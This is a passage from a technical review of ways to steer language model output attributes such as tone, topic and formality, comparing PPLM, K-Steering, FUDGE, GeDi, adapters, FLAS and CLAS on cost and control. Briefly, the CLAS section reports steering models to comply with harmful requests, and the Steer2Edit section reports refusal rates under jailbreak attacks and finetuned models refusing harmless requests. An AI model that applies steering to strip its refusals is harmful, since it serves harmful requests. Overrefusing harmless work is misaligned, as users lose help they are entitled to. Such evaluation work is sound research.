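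Doubling the steering strength doesn't necessarily double the anger or politeness of the text. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) tests several levels of intensity, using prompts such as "a little bit angry" and "very angry" and edits of different strengths. For a graded attribute, a developer needs to generate text at every level and have independent raters place it on the scale, because testing only the two extremes doesn't show whether the levels between them work.

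## Cheaper ways to get the same control

PPLM makes text generation roughly 50 times slower because it runs the language model forward and backward many times for every token. Four methods avoid most of this slowdown: backpropagating through the classifier alone, adding a direction computed in advance, reweighting the model's output probabilities, or using PPLM only to produce training examples. Each gives up something, such as edits that adapt to the text or control that transfers to new languages. But in tests that included PPLM, the last two methods gave at least as much control as it did.

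### What PPLM costs

When PPLM steers with a trained classifier, each update runs the model forward twice, on the latest token and on the soft next token, and then backward through both. A backward pass that computes no gradients for the weights takes about as much work as a forward pass, so ten updates cost about 40 passes. The program also needs a final pass with the edited cache and a pass of the original model for the KL penalty and fusion. The same reasoning gives these estimates for other settings:

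| Setting | Updates per token | Passes per update | Estimated passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0 | – | 1 |
| PPLM with a word list | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Liu and Niehues's translator | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| PPLM with a classifier | 10 | 4 | 42 |

Measured times are of the same order. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021) timed PPLM with ten updates on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token, 52 times as long as the unsteered model's 0.060 seconds. A text of 256 tokens took about 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds. The time per token also rises as the text grows, because PPLM has more stored keys and values to update.

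Reranking by generating ten candidates and keeping one raises the total to about 420 passes for each token in the final text, although a graphics card can process the candidates in parallel.

Liu and Niehues's guided translation runs at 600 sentences in 30 minutes. At that rate, a million sentences would take about 35 days. They don't report a time for unguided translation, so the slowdown is unknown.

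### Backpropagating through the classifier only

Most of PPLM's compute goes to sending the gradient back through the language model. K-Steering, which Oozeer and colleagues tested on conversational tones and debating styles, avoids this by editing the same hidden states that its classifier scores, so the gradient passes only through the classifier.

The classifier is a network with two hidden layers. To get its training data, the researchers had a language model write questions that suit any tone, with 1,184 for tones and 978 for debating styles. The model they wanted to steer then answered each question under an instruction such as to be casual. They used that instruction as the label, so nobody had to label anything by hand. They trained the classifier on the hidden state of the final token only, for 30 passes through the data, but applied it to every token when steering.

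Llama-3.2-3B has hidden states of 3,072 numbers, and a classifier for six tones on them has about 854,000 weights. Running the classifier forward and backward takes roughly 1.7 million multiplications per token, while the language model uses about three billion. One gradient step therefore adds less than 0.1% to the computation for generation. The method takes several orders of magnitude more computation than adding a fixed vector, roughly as Oozeer and colleagues say, but adding a vector takes almost none.

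#### Steering towards some attributes and away from others

Let f_k(x) be the classifier's raw score for attribute k at hidden state x, T the set of wanted attributes and A the set of unwanted ones. K-Steering minimises the loss

L(x) = −(1/|T|) Σ_{k∈T} f_k(x) + (1/|A|) Σ_{k∈A} f_k(x)

where |T| and |A| are the numbers of attributes in each set. If one set is empty, its term drops out. The edit is a step down the gradient:

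x ← x − α∇L(x)

The program can take one step or several, computing a new gradient for each. If it takes several, the step size shrinks by a constant factor γ each time, so step k, counting from zero, has size αγᵏ.

Suppose a user wants casual and concise answers that don't sound like an expert's. At some hidden state with two entries, let the gradients of the three scores be (2, 0) for casual, (0, 2) for concise and (−1, 1) for expert. The edit then goes in the direction

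½(2, 0) + ½(0, 2) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0)

This makes the text more casual but no more concise, because moving away from "expert" cancels the push towards "concise". Luke Marks, who co-wrote the K-Steering paper, reported a similar effect in practice in an early blog post. The classifier sometimes gave one of three target tones very little probability. This happened with most combinations when he averaged three steering vectors, and occasionally with K-Steering. A developer who steers several attributes at once should score each one separately, because an average can hide a missing one.

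When the program edits several tokens together, it averages the loss over all of them. The classifier scores each token's state separately, so the other tokens affect only the size of a token's edit and not its direction. With n tokens, each one gets 1/n of its own gradient. Oozeer and colleagues say averaging lets the edit take the whole sequence into account, but it does so only through the number of tokens. The same step size therefore moves the tokens of a long prompt much less than those of a short one. The blog post reports that the right step size also depended on how many texts the program processed together. Normalising each token's gradient, as PPLM does for each layer, would remove the dependence on length.

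#### Removing an attribute by reflection

To remove an attribute without choosing a step size, K-Steering has a second procedure. It computes the gradient v of the unwanted attribute's score and reflects the hidden state a in the plane at right angles to v:

a′ = a − 2 (a·v / v·v) v

If a = (2, 1) and v = (1, 0), subtracting the component of a along v twice gives (−2, 1). The more usual procedure, directional ablation, subtracts it once and leaves (0, 1).

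Reflection doesn't change the length of the hidden state, which may help keep the text coherent. But it reverses the component along v whatever its sign, so a state already at (−2, 1) moves to (2, 1), towards the attribute the user wants to remove. A safer version would reflect only when a·v is positive.

On Llama-3.2-3B, reflection removed six of ten debating styles better than ablation with a fixed direction did. The fixed direction did better on five of the six conversational tones and tied on the sixth.

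#### Setting the strength

Oozeer and colleagues set the steering strength with an automated search that takes a lot of computation. The search runs for 12 rounds of 20 graded texts each, or 240 texts for every combination of attributes. The six tones have 41 combinations of up to three, so calibrating one method on one model takes nearly 10,000 texts, not counting any comparison of layers. K-Steering can use one classifier for every combination, but it still has to be tuned separately for each.

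The search may also have put fixed vectors at a slight disadvantage. It typically started from a range of 0.1 to 1,024, and halving that range 12 times leaves it about 0.25 wide. In the blog post's tests on Llama-3.2-3B, the usable strength was about 50 for K-Steering and about 2 for averaged vectors, so an error of 0.25 matters more for the vectors.

#### Results against averaged steering vectors

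Oozeer and colleagues measured success with a separate classifier on the model's last layer. The table shows how much each method raised the average probability of the target attributes, with K-Steering first and averaged steering vectors second:

| Data and model | One attribute | Two attributes | Three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, OLMo-2-7B | 0.37 / 0.11 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.09 / 0.04 |
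| Tones, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.07 / 0.00 |
| Tones, Mistral-7B | 0.46 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.07 / 0.03 |
| Debating styles, OLMo-2-7B | 0.56 / 0.43 | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.04 |
| Debating styles, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 / 0.02 | 0.25 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.08 |

K-Steering led in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception was Mistral-7B with two tones, where averaged vectors scored 0.12 and K-Steering scored 0.09. The paper's text nevertheless says that K-Steering came first or tied in every case. The tie it mentions, on Mistral-7B with three tones, was with a third method, which finds steering vectors without labels.

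Part of the decline from one attribute to three occurs because the classifier's probabilities add up to one, so the average over three attributes can't exceed a third. Even so, gains of 0.07 to 0.09 may be too small to show in the text.

The results from the language model judge, which was used only on the combinations with the largest differences in classifier score, support K-Steering less strongly. With three attributes, the judge picked averaged vectors in three of the five cases. This is a substantial weakness in the evidence, because the main purpose of K-Steering is to control several attributes at once.

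K-Steering's advantage over averaged vectors also disappeared when the researchers edited every layer instead of one. They steered Llama-3.2-3B towards one debating style and away from another, for six pairs of styles, and had a judge score how often and how strongly the style changed. Both methods scored close to 0.8 on most pairs. K-Steering scored higher on two pairs, averaged vectors scored higher on two, and they tied on the other two. Taking up to ten smaller steps required more computation but didn't improve K-Steering's scores, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.80 on the same pairs, compared with 0.59 to 0.81 for a single step.

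The measured effect of steering depends heavily on which classifier scores it. In the blog post, Luke Marks scored the steered activations with a classifier on the same layer that he had edited. For pairs of tones on Llama-3.2-3B, the average probability rose from around 0.1 to between 0.79 and 1. In the other study, which used a last-layer classifier, the average rise for pairs on the same model was only 0.17. The studies also differed in how they chose the layer and calculated the probabilities, among other things. But the smaller rise fits a general problem with classifier guidance, which is that an edit can raise a classifier's score at one layer and have much less effect later in the model.

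#### General knowledge and what the method gives up

To check for side effects, Oozeer and colleagues gave two of the models 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while steering them towards one, two or three tones:

| Model | Unsteered | K-Steering | Averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 57.9% | 57.9% | 56.1–57.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.3% | 57.3% | 52.8–55.5% |

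K-Steering's scores are identical to the unsteered ones, even averaged over as many as 20 combinations of tones. The edits may have been harmless, or they may have been too weak to have an effect. Each prompt was long because it contained three example questions, and averaging the loss over a long prompt makes the edit to each token small. Multiple-choice questions also give edits little chance to build up, as Bhandari and Wade found.

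K-Steering omits PPLM's soft next token, so its edits don't account for which words are plausible next and can raise the classifier's score without changing the text. Oozeer and colleagues didn't test PPLM, so it is unclear how much omitting the soft token reduces control.

### Adding a direction computed in advance

The cheapest edit is a fixed steering vector. For Llama-3.2-3B, it takes 3,072 additions per token and no gradients at all. The main methods differ in how they find the vector:

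- *Activation addition* subtracts the hidden state for one prompt from the hidden state for a contrasting prompt.
- *Contrastive activation addition* averages such differences over many pairs, which reduces the influence of any one prompt's wording.
- *Inference-time intervention* trains a linear classifier on examples with and without the attribute, and takes its direction from the classifier's weights.

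Contrastive activation addition uses the mean difference as its steering vector. Oozeer and colleagues computed these vectors from 100 pairs for each attribute and compared them with K-Steering. They chose this method as their main baseline because *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* had found that it performed much better than inference-time intervention.

A fixed vector does not adapt to the text, but this is no disadvantage compared with a normalised gradient from a linear two-class classifier, which has the same direction at every activation.

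Steering towards several attributes at once is harder. Suppose three attributes have steering vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Their average has length 0.58 and moves the hidden state only a third as far towards each attribute as that attribute's own vector would. A developer can compensate by increasing the strength, but if the text stays coherent only up to a total movement of length 1, each attribute gets at most 0.58 of the movement it would get alone. The loss is greater when the vectors partly oppose one another. Oozeer and colleagues cite an earlier study that found adding vectors for several attributes "largely unsuccessful".

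For single attributes, fixed vectors came closer to K-Steering. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, K-Steering scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on the last-layer classifier when steering towards bias, refusal, toxicity or unhelpfulness, while averaged vectors scored between 0.36 and 0.49.

#### Results for formality

The researchers didn't test formality as such, but two of their tones come close to it. They defined "casual" as conversational and informal, and "expert" as formal and authoritative, with technical terms. On Llama-3.2-3B, they steered away from each tone and multiplied the success rate by the average strength of the change, which gives a score from 0 to 1:

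| Tone to remove | Fixed direction | K-Steering's reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Expert | 0.70 | 0.43 |

A fixed direction was therefore good enough for these tones, and clearly better for "expert". The formality features in *A Universal Vibe?* were also fixed, and they worked across languages.

These results concern general style. Choosing between "Sie" and "du" may be harder, because one vector would have to work for verbs, pronouns and possessives. But the model's later layers process the vector together with the context, so its effect could still differ from word to word. Testing such a vector takes only a few hundred paired sentences and no special software for gradients.

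### Reweighting the output probabilities

A program can also steer the model by changing its output probabilities instead of its activations. This requires no gradients during generation and no access to the model's internals.

#### FUDGE: predicting how the text will turn out

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, apply Bayes' rule one token at a time:

p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ p(a | x₁…xᵢ) p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

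The language model supplies the last factor. The other comes from a classifier that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute. Its training examples are all the prefixes of each labelled text, each with the label of the whole text.

This suits the German verb problem. In training data, texts that begin with "Kommst" are informal, so the classifier can learn to reject "Kommst" before any pronoun appears. Suppose the model gives "Kommen" 45% and "Kommst" 55%, and the classifier puts the chance of a formal sentence at 90% after "Kommen" and 10% after "Kommst". Multiplying these gives 0.405 and 0.055, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives "Kommen" 88%.

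PPLM's classifier, by contrast, learns only from complete texts. With a word list, PPLM favors only listed words as the next word, whereas FUDGE can favor words that lead to a listed word later. In a text about space, FUDGE generated "a mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. "Ship" wasn't on the list, but it led naturally to "Earth", which was.

To save time, FUDGE scores only the 200 tokens that the language model considers most likely, using a small recurrent network. Yang and Klein generated 420 texts of 80 tokens in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours on the same hardware. They used the same seven topics and 20 opening phrases as the original PPLM experiments:

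| | GPT-2 medium | PPLM | FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related topic words per text | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 37.1 | 43.1 | 40.7 |

The topic words in this count weren't on the lists used for steering, so a method couldn't score well by repeating its own list. The difference between PPLM and FUDGE is only just significant (p = 0.04), but human annotators saw a larger one. In direct comparisons, they judged 74% of FUDGE's texts and 45% of PPLM's to be on topic, and they rated FUDGE's slightly more fluent.

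The comparison with FUDGE used PPLM without reranking. Reranking probably wouldn't have closed the 29-point gap, since it raised PPLM's topic score by only about five percentage points in the original experiments. But FUDGE did have a large advantage, because its topic classifier was trained on ten million texts generated by GPT-2, whereas PPLM's word lists need no training.

A harder test was to complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The second line had to rhyme, follow the metre and end a sentence after exactly ten syllables. FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, a finetuned GPT-2 21% and PPLM never. PPLM's classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, probably because GPT-2's last layer doesn't hold that information in a form that a small classifier can use. FUDGE's classifiers read the text itself, so they don't depend on what the language model happens to represent. (Shakespeare's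 own lines passed only 45% of the time, because the automatic checker rejected loose rhymes and old pronunciations.)

#### FUDGE on formality

Yang and Klein also tested formality, translating informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. They trained the classifier on English sentences about entertainment and music with formality labels. A second classifier, trained on sentences about family and relationships, scored the results. These are the scores with a translation model that they had first finetuned on similar conversations:

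| | Average probability of "formal" | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model | 0.41 | 22.0 |
| PPLM | 0.40 | 21.9 |
| FUDGE | 0.48 | 22.2 |
| Translation followed by rewriting | 0.97 | 9.6 |

FUDGE's effect was statistically significant but weak, often amounting to corrected capital letters and punctuation. PPLM had no useful effect, though it was at a disadvantage. Its classifier needs the translation model's hidden states, and the formality data had no Spanish side, so the researchers had to create one by machine translation. A separate model that rewrote the finished translations made nearly all of them formal but lost much of their meaning.

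Multiplying the classifier's log-probability by a constant would make FUDGE's control stronger, but the FUDGE paper doesn't do this because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule. In the topic task, a similar setting controls how many listed words should appear. Doubling it from 4 to 8 raised the number of related topic words from 0.59 to 0.76, but also raised perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5.

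This kind of formality mostly means tidy sentences, so we can't infer much about pronouns from the results. FUDGE in its usual form also doesn't transfer between languages, because a classifier trained on English words can't judge Korean ones. For this reason, Liu and Niehues ruled out methods that work on the surface vocabulary. A classifier built on a multilingual model might transfer, but it would be slower than FUDGE's small network.

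Another limit is that FUDGE needs the probabilities of many candidate tokens. Yang and Klein point out that it can steer a model whose provider allows no access to gradients, as with GPT-3 at the time. But when Oozeer and colleagues used OpenAI's interface in 2025, they could get the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens.

#### GeDi: two small language models as a classifier

An ordinary classifier has to process each candidate token separately, so scoring every possible next token in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 50,000 passes. FUDGE reduces the computation by using a tiny classifier and scoring only 200 candidates. GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, scores the whole vocabulary in two passes.

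It finetunes a small language model to write text with or without the attribute, depending on a code at the start. For each possible next token, the program compares the probabilities under the two codes. Suppose that after "The party was", the small model gives "amazing" a probability of 0.09 under the code for positive reviews and 0.01 under the code for negative ones. If the text so far is neutral, the probability that it is positive after adding "amazing" is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 90%. For "awful", the numbers are reversed, so the result is 10%.

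For a text of t tokens, the formula is

p(a | x₁…xₜ) = p(x₁…xₜ | a)^(1/t) / [ p(x₁…xₜ | a)^(1/t) + p(x₁…xₜ | not a)^(1/t) ]

The exponent 1/t prevents small differences from accumulating over a long text. Without it, the attribute probability would approach 0 or 1 whatever the next token was, so it would give no guidance. The program raises this probability to a power ω greater than 1, multiplies it by the main model's probability for the token and rescales. It also discards some of the tokens with the lowest attribute probability.

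The comparison cancels whatever the two kinds of training text have in common. A model finetuned on film reviews makes words such as "cinematic" too likely, but it does so under both codes, so "cinematic" scores 50% and the guidance doesn't favor it. Krause and colleagues found that their finetuned review model tended to turn the openings of book chapters into film reviews when it generated the text itself, but changed the tone of text on many different subjects when they used it to guide GPT-2.

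A GeDi guide with 345 million parameters raised the time per token for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds, but generation was still about 33 times faster than with PPLM. Two passes through the guide require the same amount of computation regardless of the main model's size, so they would add about 1% to the computation for a main model with 70 billion parameters.

Krause and colleagues report that GeDi controlled text as well as or better than the earlier methods they tried. For sentiment, human raters judged text generated from 50 book openings. They also retuned PPLM's step size for the larger GPT-2, which some later comparisons did not do.

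GeDi's main drawback is that someone has to finetune a language model for the attribute, though a small one takes less than a day on one graphics card. This guide model also has to divide text into the same tokens as the main model. A tiny recurrent network as fast as GeDi gave weaker control, so a smaller guide may not solve the problem. But FUDGE succeeded with such networks, perhaps because it trains its classifier specifically to judge unfinished texts.

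GeDi doesn't avoid the harms of a biased classifier either, as Xu and colleagues' results for African-American English showed.

### Training an adapter on steered text

The last option is to use PPLM only to create training data. Madotto and colleagues used it to generate dialogue replies with a wanted attribute, then trained a small addition to the dialogue model, DialoGPT, to produce such replies without PPLM. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Here it replaces steering with finetuning and stores the classifier's influence in the new weights.

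The additions are adapters, small networks placed after each layer of the model. An adapter takes a hidden state o and returns

o + ReLU(LN(o) W_E) W_D

where LN rescales the hidden state, W_E maps it to a shorter vector, and W_D maps that back to the original length. The original weights stay frozen, as with LoRA, and each attribute adds less than 1.5% to the number of parameters. Unlike a LoRA update, an adapter can't merge into the model's existing weights because of the ReLU, so it adds a little work to every token.

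The researchers made 1,100 conversation openings from 100 dialogues and used about 880 of them for training. For each opening, PPLM generated the replies, and the adapter learned to predict them token by token. They trained six adapters, for positive and negative replies, questions, business, sport, and science and technology. Separate classifiers then scored replies to the remaining openings for five of the six:

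| | PPLM | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 75.1% | 93.0% |
| Negative | 51.7% | 73.1% |
| Business | 47.3% | 68.7% |
| Science and technology | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Sport | 59.2% | 83.1% |
| Perplexity | 45.9 | 41.6 |
| Share of distinct words | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The adapters beat PPLM, which had generated their training data, on every attribute. Human annotators also judged that the adapters' replies had the wanted attribute more often than PPLM's, and found no significant difference in how human the replies sounded.

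Selection is a likely reason. For every method, the researchers generated ten replies and kept the one the attribute classifier scored highest. If they also did this for the training data, the adapter learned from PPLM's best replies and then had its own best reply selected at test time. Training on hundreds of examples may also have averaged out some of PPLM's occasional mistakes.

The test was probably somewhat easy for the adapters. The researchers cut the openings from each dialogue with a sliding window of two turns and then divided them at random into training and test sets, so many test openings must share a turn with a training opening. A test on new conversations would show more clearly how well the adapters generalise.

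Their replies were also less varied. The researchers read 200 of them and found that the negative adapter relied heavily on words such as "horrible", "terrible" and "worst". It could also ignore the conversation. When someone described putting up a Christmas tree with colourful lights, it replied, "That sounds like the absolute most boring thing. EVER." PPLM replied to the same message that LEDs "always seem to fail", which is negative but more natural.

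Madotto and colleagues report that PPLM takes 148.5 seconds per token and the adapter takes 0.123, a ratio of about 1,200. The PPLM figure is hard to believe. It is nearly 50 times what Krause and colleagues measured on a larger model, though they used a faster graphics card. At 148.5 seconds per token and 15 tokens per reply, generating the training data for all six attributes would have taken more than four months on one card. The figure may be the time for a whole reply or for all ten candidates. Since an adapter needs only one pass per token, it is more plausibly about 40 to 50 times faster than PPLM.

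Distillation needed about 880 steered replies per adapter, so even with the smaller saving, a service that expects to generate several thousand replies with the same attribute would use less computation by training an adapter. For a handful of replies, running PPLM directly uses less.

Distillation makes most sense when the available labels come from a different kind of text than the model should write. Madotto and colleagues had labelled film reviews and news articles but no positive or negative dialogues. Finetuning on the reviews would have taught the model to write reviews, so they used PPLM to generate examples of dialogue from the labels. Someone who already has suitable examples can finetune on them directly.

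The same approach could help with informal Portuguese, where Liu and Niehues had no labelled sentences and guidance worked better than finetuning on other languages. They didn't try it, but a developer could translate a few thousand sentences with guidance, have a Portuguese speaker or a separate classifier remove the formal ones, and finetune on the rest. Without this filtering, an adapter would also learn the mistakes, since 16% to 26% of the guided translations that the scoring program could classify were still formal.

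## Choosing between steering, finetuning and prompting on recent models

GPT-2 could only continue text, so users couldn't ask it for a formal tone. Current chat models follow instructions, so prompting is now the first thing to try. On AxBench, the main benchmark comparing the three approaches, prompting beat finetuning, which beat every steering method. Steering methods from 2026 do better, and some match or beat finetuning when examples are scarce. Most of them compute no classifier gradient while the model generates text, so they are more alternatives to classifier guidance than evidence for it.

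### Prompting against 144 examples

On AxBench, a linear classifier's direction steered worse than the mean difference. Wu and colleagues also tested prompting and finetuning on this benchmark. For each concept, they had 72 responses that contained it and 72 that didn't. The classifier and the mean difference used all 144, and finetuning used only the 72 that contained the concept. Prompting used none of them. Instead, another language model wrote an instruction for the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request.

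A language model judge gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (C), for answering the request (I) and for fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A response with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. These are the averages for the two Gemma-2 models, each steered at two layers:

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
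|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full finetuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean difference | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Linear classifier | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, which a response gets when all three of its marks are 1. An average of 0.10 therefore means that about nine in ten responses failed completely on at least one of the three criteria, even though the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept.

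Prompting improved by half on the larger model, while LoRA and the steering methods changed little. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but it would be surprising if stronger models were worse at following instructions. The concepts come from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues say are skewed towards particular words and include few abstract ideas, so they are not much like formality.

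AxBench counts LoReFT as finetuning, although it doesn't change the model's weights. LoReFT trains a low-rank change to the hidden states to predict the words of the example responses, which is also the objective of finetuning. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction partly on that objective and partly to detect the concept. Both did far better than directions found only by telling two sets of activations apart. An edit's training objective seems to matter more than whether the edit is made to the weights or the activations. But the objective isn't enough by itself, since another steering vector, trained only to predict the responses, came last with an average of 0.03.

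### A learned edit that beats prompting

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, introduced FLAS, the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. Like PPLM, it moves the activations in several small steps, but a trained network v sets the direction of each one. The network reads the current hidden state h, the time and a written description c of the concept:

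h ← h + (T/N) v(h, kT/N, c)

Here k counts the steps from zero, N is the number of steps and T sets the strength. The main experiments used N = 3 and T = 2 for every concept.

On concepts absent from its training data, FLAS scored 1.015 with the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.762 for prompting. With the larger model, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. I read the larger model's result as a tie, because the gap of 0.022 is smaller than the uncertainty in FLAS's score with the smaller model (95% interval 0.968 to 1.060).

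Using several steps worked better than using one, which scored 0.837 on the smaller model, but ten steps did no better than three. In the K-Steering experiments, extra gradient steps brought no improvement. A network can be trained so that its later steps are useful, whereas a classifier's gradient only points towards a higher score from that classifier.

A small team would struggle to get enough training data for FLAS. It overtook prompting only when trained on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts, and the full version used 16,000. Its network has 98 million parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger, so it would not be worth training for one attribute. Someone with a trained FLAS network would describe the attribute in words, much as in a prompt, and use any labelled sentences for testing.

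### Steering with ten examples

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, worked at the other end of the scale. Their method, CLAS, keeps a fixed direction d for each layer but lets the strength depend on the hidden state:

h ← h + (c · [h, 1]) d

The strength is the dot product of a trained vector c and [h, 1], the hidden state with a 1 added at the end. For example, if c = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), the strength at h = (1, 0.5) is 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. At h = (−0.5, 0.5) it is −0.2, so the same direction now pushes the other way. In one test, CLAS made one field of a structured answer negative and the next positive, which a fixed strength can't do.

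CLAS gets its direction from a classifier trained on labelled prompts, 200 for most tasks. It learns the strengths from ten prompts paired with the desired answers, and the training objective is again to predict those answers. CLAS is therefore close to finetuning, because it trains a rank-one change to the hidden states, though the classifier fixes the direction of that change in advance.

Hsu and colleagues compared it with LoRA and ReFT on 11 tasks, with 50 test prompts for each. LoRA and ReFT had the same example answers but not the labelled prompts. The table gives average accuracy for CLAS first and LoRA second:

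| Example answers | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.0 / 71.0 | 83.6 / 75.5 | 86.5 / 71.7 | 58.9 / 56.8 |
| 100 | 90.8 / 89.6 | 82.7 / 87.2 | 88.6 / 87.7 | 68.5 / 75.5 |
| 450 | 90.1 / 87.4 | 86.4 / 82.1 | 89.5 / 86.6 | 69.6 / 68.7 |

With ten answers, CLAS had a large lead over LoRA on three of the models. Part of that lead comes from one task, getting a model to comply with harmful requests, on which LoRA scored 2% or less. Without that task, LoRA's score rises to 78.8% on the Qwen model, compared with 86.3% for CLAS, and to 82.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 83.5% for CLAS.

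With 100 answers, the two methods were about level on the Qwen model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and LoRA led on the two smaller Llama models. CLAS was ahead again with 450, but mostly because LoRA's accuracy fell on all four models, by as much as 6.8 points. More data of the same kind shouldn't make LoRA worse. The researchers kept the rest of the setup the same for every data size, so LoRA may have needed different training settings. I wouldn't take the bottom row as evidence that steering beats a well-tuned LoRA with 450 examples.

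The averages also hide big differences between tasks. These are the results on Qwen2.5-7B with ten example answers, including a plain instruction:

| Task | Instruction | CLAS | Fixed strength | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overly complex vocabulary | 85 | 89 | 69 | 32 | 31 |
| Positive sentiment | 94 | 96 | 92 | 73 | 92 |
| Translation into Chinese or French | 96 | 77 | 51 | 98 | 98 |
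| Refusing unsafe requests | 68 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 94 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 13 | 88 | 76 | 1 | 0 |

The instruction needed no examples, and it was within a few points of the best method on vocabulary, sentiment and translation. Over the ten tasks other than harmful requests, it averaged 86.8%, compared with 86.3% for CLAS. The instruction fell well behind only on the two tasks about refusal, where it conflicts with how the model was trained to treat such prompts. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which follows instructions less well, the instruction averaged 55.9%, compared with 58.3% for CLAS, 62.4% for LoRA and 65.1% for ReFT.

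In these tests, only the prompted models were asked to show the behaviour, not the steered or finetuned ones. This makes the comparison clean, but a developer can prompt and steer a model at the same time, and the study doesn't show how much steering adds to a good instruction.

Letting the steering strength vary, as CLAS does, helped little with style. Averaged over the four models, it added 1.5 points for sentiment and subtracted 4.75 for vocabulary, whereas it added 34 for step-by-step reasoning. PPLM's sentiment settings make every edit the same size, and judging by these results, that probably doesn't hurt PPLM much.

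The choice of direction mattered less here than on AxBench. At a fixed strength, steering with a linear classifier's weights averaged 68.0% over the four models, and steering with the mean difference averaged 66.6%. Hsu and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and steered every layer, while Wu and colleagues trained on every token and steered one layer. A linear classifier's direction therefore does not always steer as poorly as it did on AxBench.

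### What finetuning does to the rest of the model

Two other studies found that finetuning on a small set of examples did more damage than a careful edit, but the finetuning baseline was weak in both.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, looked at vectors added to a model's attention queries. Adding λr to a query changes its match with the key of token j by

λ (r · kⱼ) / √d

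where d is the length of the key. If the change is the same for every token, the attention doesn't move at all. A vector can therefore steer only by redirecting attention, and in doing so it can draw attention away from words that the model needs. In one test, a steered Llama-3.1-8B model answered a question about a pizza order by saying that the cost wasn't provided, though the question gave it as $15. Out of 100 maths questions, the steered model wrongly claimed that information was missing in 11. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 53%.

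Their method, SKOP, finds the few tokens that get most of the attention on ordinary tasks. It then removes the parts of the steering vector that would shift attention from those tokens to others, but only in the 20% of attention heads most at risk of this shift. On the same 100 questions, accuracy was 70%, with one false claim that information was missing.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | LoRA | Query vector | SKOP |
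|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 55.4 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Average of four general tests | 59.6 | 34.2 | 26.6 | 55.5 |

Luo and colleagues also varied the number of training examples for truthfulness. SKOP beat LoRA at every size, and the model's general ability fell steadily with more data under LoRA but held up under SKOP. But they trained only one LoRA configuration, on the query and key matrices alone, and present it as a reference point rather than a full comparison. LoRA cut the model's score in school mathematics from 75.2 to 29.0. That loss looks more like overtraining than a limit of finetuning. In the translation experiments on NLLB-200, finetuning stopped after a few dozen updates, and translation quality went up.

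In principle, the warning about attention also applies to PPLM, because PPLM edits the stored keys. A steered translator could stop attending to part of the source sentence and leave it out of the translation. Luo and colleagues tested only edits to queries, so the size of the risk is unknown, but it is a good reason to check steered output for missing content as well as tone.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, went further and turned the steering vector into a change of weights. For each attention head and each neuron, with weights W, the method computes

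ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

where v̂ is the steering direction scaled to length 1 and k̂ is Wᵀv scaled in the same way. The number λ depends on how closely the component's average output already points along v, and it is zero for components with little connection to the attribute. The calculation involves no training, and the edited model runs at normal speed. It is no longer a frozen model.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Steer2Edit raised the refusal rate under jailbreak attacks from 49.9% to 88.2%, but average accuracy on three general tests fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Sun and colleagues also finetuned models on the positive examples used to build the steering vectors. Full finetuning also raised refusals, but the models began to refuse harmless requests and their general accuracy dropped sharply, most of all for Mistral-7B. Full finetuning did about as well as activation steering at shortening a model's reasoning.

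Rank-one LoRA had almost no effect in any of Sun and colleagues' tests, which they attribute to its limited capacity. The CLAS experiments count against that as a general explanation, because rank-one LoRA learned to translate from ten examples there and scored 97% or 98% on three of the four models. Training settings and data must therefore account for much of the difference between the studies. A team considering LoRA will learn more from a short run of its own, stopped when results on held-out sentences no longer improve, than from LoRA's baseline score in another paper.

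### What a fixed vector can and can't add

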